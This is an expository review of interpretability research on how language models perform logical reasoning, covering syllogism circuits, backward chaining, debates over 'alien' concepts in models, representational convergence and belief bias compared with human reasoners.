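Recalling facts and choosing rhymes both depend on what a model has learned about the world, but formal logic should not. "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. B, the middle term, connects the two premises and does not appear in the conclusion.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied this syllogism in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They left off the final letter and counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. It did so 67% of the time. They describe the process in four stages:

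1. Some attention heads find the earlier words "A are" and favour the letter that followed them, which is B.
2. Other heads match the second B with the first.
3. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a signal against B.
4. Later heads carry this signal and information about C to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

To locate these heads, the researchers replaced the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the connection between the premises. They then restored individual activations from the intact prompt. Restoring the layer 11 head moved the prediction back towards C. When they replaced the outputs of the circuit's attention heads with averages, the preference for C shrank. It returned in full when they kept those heads and averaged all the others. The circuit also worked when they changed letters to numbers and "All ... are" to "Each ...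 is".

Real words disturbed the circuit more than letters did. The circuit was still enough for syllogisms with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." With false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone could not restore its performance. Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the first premise, which should not affect whether the model prefers C, the right answer, to B. The average effect was close to zero with letters, but with words the preference for the right answer fell by an average of 0.66 points in the model's scores, although the effect varied widely between examples. They conclude that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit.

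Several newer models handled the same task better:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B had a circuit compatible with GPT-2 Medium's, while the Qwen models suppressed the middle term at the end of the prompt instead. Kim and colleagues also found that the attention heads' contributions became more complex in larger GPT-2 models.

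Kim and colleagues say that the circuit corrects an initial error, whereas a human expert would systematically apply abstract rules. They are comparing the circuit with an ideal of expert reasoning, not with measurements of people, but they are right that suppressing a repeated term is not a rule of inference. In "All A are B. All C are B", the term B is also repeated, yet it doesn't follow that all A are C. Crossing out the repeated term would still lead to that conclusion. They analysed only valid forms, so it is unclear whether the models would avoid this mistake.

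Another weakness of their measure is that it doesn't quite test whether a model can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. "All A are B" is valid but uninformative, because it repeats the first premise. A model that ranks C higher has predicted which conclusion the writer is likely to draw.

The results on other forms also count against a general logical ability. GPT-2 Medium reached 60% accuracy on four of the 15 forms that are valid without further assumptions, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. On eight forms, the model preferred the middle term more than half the time. Its lowest accuracy was 4%, on arguments such as "All cats are mammals. No lizards are mammals. Therefore, no lizards are cats."

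### Finding the right rule and the right fact

In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google studied larger models on a problem with irrelevant information. A typical prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". It then states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. After four or six worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". Before it can write that "A", it must work out which rule the question concerns and which fact satisfies it.

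Mistral-7B wrote correct proofs for about 70% of these "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a version that also included "and". Every wrong proof on the "or" problems started with a wrong letter, so the researchers focused on the forward pass that produces the first letter.

Researchers identified 13 important attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, which form four groups. Rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C in the rules. Rule-moving heads carry the result to the colon before the answer. From there, fact-processing heads attend to the sentence "A is true", and decision heads select the letter A.

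The main causal test used a second prompt that asked about E instead of C, so that the proof had to start with D. The researchers ran the original prompt but froze every head outside the circuit at its value from the second prompt. They then measured how strongly the model preferred A to D as a share of its normal preference, so 1 means no change and −1 means an equally strong preference for D.

| Heads that work normally | Preference for the right letter |
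|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |

Each group is therefore necessary, and the 13 heads together are nearly enough to make the answer change with the question. But the two prompts contain the same rules, facts and worked examples, so the frozen heads could supply anything that doesn't depend on the question, such as how a proof should look. The circuit explains how the model selects a line of argument but doesn't account for everything the model needs to write one.

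A more specific test supports the account of the rule-locating heads. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then reran the original prompt, replacing the activations that heads use to recognise a rule's position with those from the swapped prompt. This weakened the right answer most when applied to the rule-locating heads, as expected if those heads then found the wrong rule.

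For "or", the relevant fact is the true one among those the rule mentions, so a model could find it without representing what "or" means. The evidence for logic is better in Gemma-2-27B, which had to solve the "and" problems as well. It has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and replacing these heads' activations with those for the other word strongly affected the answer. Its circuit is also less strictly sequential, because some fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads.

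The researchers call all three models lazy because the models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. A person who reads a page of rules before knowing the question might well do the same. The researchers also trained three-layer networks on this task alone. These networks were almost always right, but they began working out the answer earlier and mixed processing the facts with writing the proof. Accurate networks therefore don't always work in readable steps.

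These results don't show how much wording matters. The researchers used one template with single letters because the questions in ordinary reasoning tests vary too much for systematic interventions. They also didn't test longer chains of rules.

### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small network to study multi-step reasoning. The network received the connections of a tree, a branching diagram in which each point except the root has exactly one parent. The connections were in shuffled order, and the network had to write the path from the root to a given goal. This resembles a proof that moves from a premise to a conclusion through a series of "if ... then" rules. The network had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and found the complete path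 in 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

The network works mainly by backward chaining, a method programmers had long used in logical AI systems. Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9. The first layer joins each point to its parent, so the position for 9 also contains 7. The network starts at the goal, 9. The second layer finds 7, the third finds 4, and the fourth reaches the root, 1. The network can now write 4 as the next point after 1. Starting from the goal avoids branches that lead elsewhere, because each point can have many descendants but has only one parent.

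Because each layer after the first can climb one connection, this method handles paths of up to five connections. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other points in the tree at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the text that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them when they overlap. If that fails too, it favours points directly below the current one that have further branches, because moving to a dead end helps only if it is the goal.

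Brinkmann and colleagues tested the backward-chaining explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input that should mean the same thing if the explanation is right. For example, if the third layer stores the point two steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point there. This test is more demanding than showing that a component matters, because it checks what information the component provides. The network kept almost all of its performance under these replacements on paths of up to five connections. On longer paths, the explanation failed for the last two layers, which do other work there. Interfering with the stored partial paths had almost no effect on short paths but a large effect on long ones, as the account predicts.

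The network was trained only on numbered trees, so familiar content can't bias it. However, the notation helps it by using different tokens for a number at the start and at the end of a connection. The researchers analysed the mechanism in detail only for lists that begin at the bottom of the tree, and they don't claim that large language models solve such problems in the same way.

The limit of five connections comes from the number of layers and would not apply to a network that wrote down its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can trace such a path from the goal back to the root if it writes one step at a time. If it writes in two stages, it can also give the path from root to goal.

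### Two mechanisms for one fact about bananas

In these examples, a model's knowledge or premises lead to a conclusion much as they would in an argument. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study of Haiku, has described a finding that fits this pattern less well. One part of a model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and a different part supplies the judgement that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

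Accounts of the experiment differ. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* reports that the model treated a correct statement, "bananas are yellow", and an incorrect one, "bananas are red", as different kinds of problem. That would be a stranger result, since accepting the first and rejecting the second seem to require the same knowledge. In both accounts, the model does not check every claim against a single store of facts.

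In logic, "Bananas are yellow" and "It is true that bananas are yellow" are either both true or both false. A model with separate mechanisms for them could assert one and deny the other, with no internal step to detect the conflict. Researchers who find a sound inference in one kind of prompt therefore can't assume that the model will use the same knowledge when the question is phrased differently. Separate mechanisms are not in themselves alien to human reasoning, since many people recognise the correct spelling of a word that they can't spell unaided.

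### Readable circuits are easier to find

Researchers who look for the steps of an argument may overlook computation that doesn't resemble one. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes. They say that even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the selection is "undoubtedly a biased sample". They treat their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are.

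A graph can be unreadable because the procedure is strange or because the tool missed the relevant parts, so the remaining three-quarters don't show that Haiku usually works in an alien way. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in French, for instance, a crucial link from the idea of an opposite to the idea of "large" seemed to run through attention, which the graphs treat as fixed. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to include such links.

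The steps may also look readable only because the features belong to a substitute network built to be readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* partly addresses this worry by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons and finding neurons with causal effects on a variety of tasks. The strongest answer is still an intervention that changes what the original model writes. Some of the effects on intermediate features follow automatically from how Lindsey and colleagues carry out their interventions, so the model's output of "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues also named and grouped the features before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the labels to fit.

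The studies of formal logic involve a different kind of selection, because the researchers chose the problems to suit the method. *A Implies B* explains that a problem that is too simple would reveal little, while one that is too complex would make the causal analysis unworkable. The studies use short prompts that follow a fixed pattern, on models with at most 27 billion parameters. Even so, the three-layer networks mixed their steps together, and Kim and colleagues found only erratic patterns in the two smallest Pythia models. Because the method can fail to find an orderly circuit, it is more informative when it does find one.

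### Valid steps, and human ones

The label "inferential" best fits the small network that climbs trees. Its main method is valid, works on new trees and accounts for nearly all of its performance within five connections. Beyond that the network may have to guess, so the label applies to the method and not to everything the network does. Gemma's circuit also handles arbitrary letters, but it leads to a wrong proof too often to be a reliable rule. The Dallas example has the form of a valid argument, although the model supplies the premises from memory and has a shortcut to the same answer. The label fits GPT-2 Medium's handling of syllogisms least well, because the model crosses out a repeated term, which gives the right answer only for some arguments.

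In their main steps, these circuits do little that is alien to human reasoning. A person could also go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, choose a rhyme before writing the line, or find the relevant rule before looking for the relevant fact. A network differs more from a person in how it organises the work. It can work upward from several points of a tree at once and store the results at the positions of commas. It can also run a shortcut alongside a chain of reasoning, as Haiku runs two paths in parallel when it adds.

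That comparison relies mostly on how people would describe their reasoning or how a textbook would present it. People may also suppress a tempting first answer, or recall a conclusion and come up with the argument afterwards.

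## Studies of internal concepts

In the circuit studies, researchers could follow a model's steps because its features had familiar meanings, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". A model that divided up the world differently would be harder to follow, even if each of its steps were valid. It would be alien in concepts only if it relied on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. A model that counted bats as birds would not meet this standard, because it would be disagreeing with us about a category we both have.

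### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) use "alien content" for what a system represents or expresses that people have no way of saying. In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining program medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media activity and GPS tracks. The program identifies one crucial factor and points to some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which people could name. But it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", and then we would struggle to say even what kind of thing it was.

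In that case we would at least know that the program had found a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that makes maps and keeps revising its own conventions. It might eventually combine spatial, temporal and political relations in a scheme that nobody could recognise as a map. Output in English wouldn't rule out alien content either. They argue that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

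Translation would fail here because it requires the same content on both sides. Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives. One is to find a content of our own that plays a similar role. For example, some philosophers think that "Ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it, have different kinds of content, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand most of what is going on. The other is to adopt the program's alien category, such as by coining a word for whatever it covers.

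If people can adopt a category in this way, it may be alien only temporarily. But having a new word for the category does not guarantee that they understand it, since they might have to ask the program every time whether the word applied. Cappelen and Dever claim only that AI systems could have alien content. They discuss this possibility in a chapter headed "Speculative Thoughts" in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), their book defending the view that language models have minds.

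### Xeno-representations

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) claim that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and they propose research into these "xeno-representations". To qualify as one, a pattern in the model's activations must reliably track something across many contexts and play a part in the model's computation.

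Their proposal separates locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when they strengthen it, without knowing what it stands for. Similarly, biologists have described the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whale calls but still don't know what much of this structure does.

Pierucci and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might say that all of these overturn an expectation. They suggest that the model could be tracking something more specific, which "overturned expectation" only approximates.

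The separation is useful, but it doesn't show that xeno-representations exist. Pierucci and colleagues report no actual case, and some of their invented ones don't fit their definition. The "echoid", for example, makes distant positions in a text more likely to share a letter. It would be odd for a model to track this, but Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people could describe it completely.

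### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. They treat the activations at one point in a forward pass as a state, and any set of states as a property. A network with two switches, each on or off, has four states and therefore 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, properties. One property is "exactly one switch is on", which covers two states.

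A description is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. If the network has infinitely many states, however, a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that no numbered list can contain all its properties. In symbols,

$$|\mathcal{D}|\ \leq\ |\mathbb{N}|\ <\ |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of properties with a finite description, ℕ is the set of counting numbers, and 𝒫(𝒵) is the set of all properties of the states 𝒵. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

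Computers store activations to limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but argue that the descriptions would be impossibly long. If a network has *N* states, it has 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties, and some of them need a description of at least *N* binary digits. A network of only 300 on-off switches has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

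The mathematics is correct, but it concerns possible properties, and nearly all of these are arbitrary collections of states with no pattern. Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show which properties a trained model uses. The argument applies equally to brains, which also have properties that no finite description captures if we treat the firing rates of neurons as continuous. Even a thermostat measures a quantity with infinitely many possible values, but it responds only to whether the temperature is below 19 degrees. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a model's concepts are more alien than a person's.

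Another problem is that a network's program and weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes. When researchers locate a pattern by experiment, they can also write down their procedure, which is finite too. Every xeno-representation they could find would therefore be among the describable properties, so the infinitely many properties that can't be described are irrelevant. What matters is whether a distinction has a description that a person can understand. A list of a billion weights would not help anyone, but we can't learn whether a more understandable description exists by counting properties.

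### How to look for a xeno-representation

The proposed experiments start inside the model and leave interpretation until last. Researchers first look for a pattern that recurs across prompts and datasets. They then intervene on it and check whether the outcome changes:

$$P_{s+\delta}(Y)\ \neq\ P_{s}(Y)$$

Here *P<sub>s</sub>*(*Y*) is the probability of an outcome *Y*, such as the model refusing a request, when the researchers set the pattern's strength to *s*, and *δ* is the change in strength. They compare the result with an unmodified run on the same prompt and with equally large changes in random directions, because any large change can alter the output. Anyone who tests enough patterns and outcomes will find some link by chance, so the researchers should fix the test in advance and run it on new data.

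Researchers can also map how the pattern relates to others, for instance by measuring which representations lie near it. They try to say what it means only after that. A pattern remains a candidate if its effects are stable but human descriptions of it are poor or keep changing.

That last condition is the hardest to interpret. Researchers can fail to describe a pattern because their labelling tool is weak, because the pattern mixes several ordinary concepts, or because nobody has thought of the right description yet. The lack of a good description therefore doesn't show that a candidate is alien, although finding one would show that it is not. Researchers could make the test more demanding by showing people many examples and checking whether they learn to predict when the pattern will be active. People who learned to do this would have acquired something close to the concept.

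### Methods that start from human labels

Most research on models' concepts starts with a human concept and looks for it in the activations. To train a probe for truthfulness, researchers first label sentences as true or false. In methods that compare contrasting prompts, a person chooses the contrast. To find a "persona vector", a direction in the activations for a character trait, researchers start with a description of the trait in ordinary language.

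These methods would find human concepts in a model whether they made up nearly all of its representations or only a small part. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. A network could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts, perhaps because they look for those.

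Sparse autoencoders only partly avoid this bias, because people often judge an autoencoder by how easy its features are to name. Features that match understandable properties of the input may also have little causal effect on the model's computation, as Menon and colleagues found in experiments on models of formal languages (cited by Pierucci and colleagues).

Because of this bias, nobody can use the published findings to estimate what share of a model's concepts are human ones. The bias doesn't undermine individual findings supported by interventions. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in models' activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. The researchers' choice to look for refusal can't explain why the intervention worked.

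### Where models' concepts resemble ours

Some of the best evidence of overlap with human reasoning comes from how models arrange concepts. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles, and use these circles in calculations. Counting four days on from Friday leads around the circle, past Sunday, to Tuesday. The circles in the number helix wrap around in the same way. People also think of the week as a cycle. The researchers chose to study weekdays, but a model could have stored them in many other arrangements.

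Du and colleagues (2025) gave models three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. They then derived 66 dimensions of similarity to account for the answers. The objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people, and the researchers could interpret the dimensions. Because the dimensions come from the models' answers, the method shows how models judge objects but not which activations they use.

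*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied models' sense of time by having 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million pairs for each model. The larger models rated years as more alike the further they were from about 2025. This resembles the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, under which people notice a given difference less when the quantities are larger.

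For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of a reference year *R*, the researchers modelled the distance as

$$d(i,j)=\big|\log|R-i|-\log|R-j|\big|$$

With 2025 as the reference year, 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years away, and the distance between them is the difference between the natural logarithms of those numbers, about 0.69. The years 1815 and 1825 are 210 and 200 years away, so their distance is only about 0.05. Both pairs are ten years apart, but the distance for the recent pair is about 14 times as large. For most models, this formula predicted the ratings better than formulas based on the size of the numbers or on how many digits differ.

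Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 because estimating it from the ratings gave results they could not interpret. A separate method put it at 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the models' "present" is only approximate. The study also compares the models with a general law about perception, not with people who rated the same years.

The researchers found neurons inside the models that respond more to a number when it is labelled as a year. In several of the larger models, these neurons were least active near the reference year, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the neurons produce the ratings.

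The pattern may come largely from the training text. Li and colleagues also examined three embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and found that years in the distant past and future were already bunched together. They suggest that text contains few distinct events for future years, which would make those years hard to tell apart. If so, the resemblance to people is partly predictable from training. Li and colleagues don't expect the resemblance to hold everywhere, and warn that differences in design and experience could also lead models to think in ways people can't anticipate.

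### Where they differ

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models directly with people. The human data came from three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which participants judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers used k-means, a standard method, to sort the same items into groups based on their vectors in over 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

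The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple methods from the early 2010s that learn vectors from which words occur together, also did about as well as modern models. Recovering the broad categories therefore takes little more than word statistics, so the match with human categories is weak evidence that a model has a human-like mind.

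The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers ranked words such as "robin" and "penguin" by how close their vectors were to the vector for "bird", then compared that order with people's ratings of how typical each bird is. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Most models scored below 0.2, though one BERT model reached 0.38.

This is a real difference in how the vectors are arranged, but it may not extend to all the information a model contains about birds. The researchers measured typicality at the input layer, before any processing, and at the layer that best separated the categories. Information about typicality could be stored elsewhere or in a form other than closeness to the word "bird". The researchers also needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

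Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information aggressively while people keep more nuance. They scored each way of grouping the items with

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\times\text{distortion}$$

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. It is 1 bit for eight animals in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each animal has its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and *β* sets how much distortion adds to the score. A lower score means a more efficient grouping, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories.

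But the comparison favours the models. The score measures distortion by how spread out the models' own vectors are within each group, and k-means forms groups by keeping that spread small. Any grouping made for another purpose would probably score worse, even if it preserved more nuance. The finding on typicality is better evidence of a difference, but we don't need alien concepts to explain it. Typicality is a human concept, and we can say exactly how the models' vectors depart from it.

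Alien concepts might also be in the part of the activations that current methods can't reconstruct, such as the 22% error that remained with the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. That error could contain distinctions that people lack, but it could equally contain familiar concepts that were too rare for the transcoder to have room for, or the transcoder's own inaccuracies. The size of the error therefore doesn't show how much of it is alien.

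### Do models converge on the same concepts?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models move towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. If separately trained models do arrive at the same representations, those representations might reflect the world more than the details of any one model.

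Researchers can test this without naming any concepts. They give two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and compare how each model arranges them. One measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Other measures, which Gröger and colleagues call global, compare the whole arrangement. Two models would match locally but differ globally if both placed "cat" next to "dog" and "rabbit", but one placed animals in general closer to plants and the other placed them closer to vehicles.

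Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise just because networks get wider or deeper. They corrected for this by calculating the score expected if the items in the two models were randomly mismatched. After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Models still matched to a significant extent in which items were neighbours, including across text and images, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

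Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the disagreement by ranking the possible criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The original hypothesis is that agreement meets the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is close to the weakest. This is a good reason to prefer the weaker hypothesis, at least until someone finds agreement that meets a stricter criterion.

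Convergence also leaves open what the shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern activates for horses and also for cows seen on a dark night. It might represent horses and be wrong about the cows, or it might represent "horse or cow at night" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't settle which. The paper suggests that researchers look at what a system uses the pattern for.

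Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that no human makes. But they also mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. If that is right, alien concepts would be more likely among features peculiar to one model.

### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates how much of a model's activity the model could put into words, using Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens, which assumes that every layer stores information in the same form as the final layer.

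The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the network's final layer, at the current token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Averaging picks out what a pattern tends to make the model produce in general, rather than in one text. Converting the result into token scores gives a list of words the model is disposed to produce. Each token has its own direction in the activations, and the J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

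In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the copied sentence.

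The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a concept when they asked the model to talk about it, and split them into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically made up 6 to 7% of the concept's variation. They then repeated the swapping test with each part, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the outside part had no effect.

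The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so it is not surprising that it affects what a model says. The finding that the model also uses it to reason is more informative. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, a model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction of the method on an open model, but it doesn't independently test the main claims.

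The model cannot report a large part of the network's activity, at least in single words, but this part is not necessarily alien. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it just to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech came next, the word did appear. Both times the model used the distinction between adjectives and other parts of speech, which any grammar book explains.

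A language model's inability to report most of its activity is no evidence that its concepts are alien, because people can't report much of their own processing either. Speakers put adjectives in the right place without thinking of the word "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues likewise compare the activity outside the J-space with the processing that lets people keep their balance or recognise a face.

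Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is a poor tool for finding alien concepts because it is tied to the model's vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that it misses even familiar concepts that take several tokens to write, though they are working on extensions for these. Pierucci and colleagues mention another tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences and then reconstructs them from the description alone. Whatever is missing from the reconstruction was lost when the activations were put into words, and that would be a more promising place to look. But a vague description could also lose something quite ordinary, so researchers would still have to test each candidate separately.

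## Experiments that compare models with people

Studies of circuits and features show how a model reaches an answer, but they rely on textbooks and people's own accounts of their thinking for the human side of the comparison. Psychologists have used reasoning tasks to measure how people think, including where they go wrong. Researchers can give models the same tasks and compare the models' answers, errors and timing with people's.

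### Belief bias

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example with an unbelievable conclusion: "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This argument is valid even though its first premise is false. The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but isn't valid, because the same reasoning would imply that mice are flowers, since mice also need water.

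People often judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard found that participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Participants also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They recruited 625 people online, and each person answered one syllogism and one question from each of two other tasks. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, without having it write a chain of thought.

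Both the people and the models judged syllogisms more accurately when the logic agreed with their beliefs. They also tended to find the same arguments difficult, even among arguments of the same type. The models were less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer.

The other harder task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every D must have a 3 on the back. To test the rule, people must turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break it. Many choose the D and the 3 instead. They do better when the rule is about drinking age and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

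Realistic rules helped the models too, but they made different mistakes from people. People more often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. This is some evidence that models use a different procedure from people, but it isn't strong, because some models' errors looked more human when the researchers scored the probabilities another way.

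In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people who had answered all 64 types of syllogism. The syllogisms used unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that beliefs would not affect the answers. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half of the time and the best model about 75% of the time.

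Some of the models' errors matched well-known human ones. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. People gave that answer only 3% of the time. The three types of syllogism on which people were most consistently wrong in this way also stood out in the PaLM 2 results.

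The models differed greatly from people on the other 37 types, where the right answer is "nothing follows". People were reluctant to choose it, and the models almost never did. Eisape and colleagues got the models to give this answer by questioning them differently, so the gap came partly from the test.

Shared errors like these count against both the claim that models are merely logical and the claim that their procedure is alien. A model whose verdict depends on whether it "believes" the conclusion isn't following valid rules of inference on that task, because those rules don't depend on belief. And there is no obvious reason an alien procedure would fail on the same arguments as people.

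The evidence against an alien procedure is weaker, because the models learned from text that contains people's mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy those mistakes. Alternatively, relying on belief may help a model predict text that is mostly believable, just as it helps people in mostly familiar situations. The bias would be predictable from training in both cases, but it would arise for similar reasons in models and people only in the second.

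### What newer models do with the same arguments

Human-like errors began to disappear early. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that they appeared in OpenAI's earlier models and were gone in ChatGPT. For belief bias, a chain of thought makes a large difference. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms of all 64 types. Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to reason at length, had these accuracies:

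| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 97% | 95% |
| Valid | Implausible | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 97% | 100% |

They measured the bias by averaging two differences in accuracy (*A*):

$$CE=\tfrac12\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, plausible}}-A_{\text{valid, implausible}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{invalid, implausible}}-A_{\text{invalid, plausible}}\big)\Big]$$

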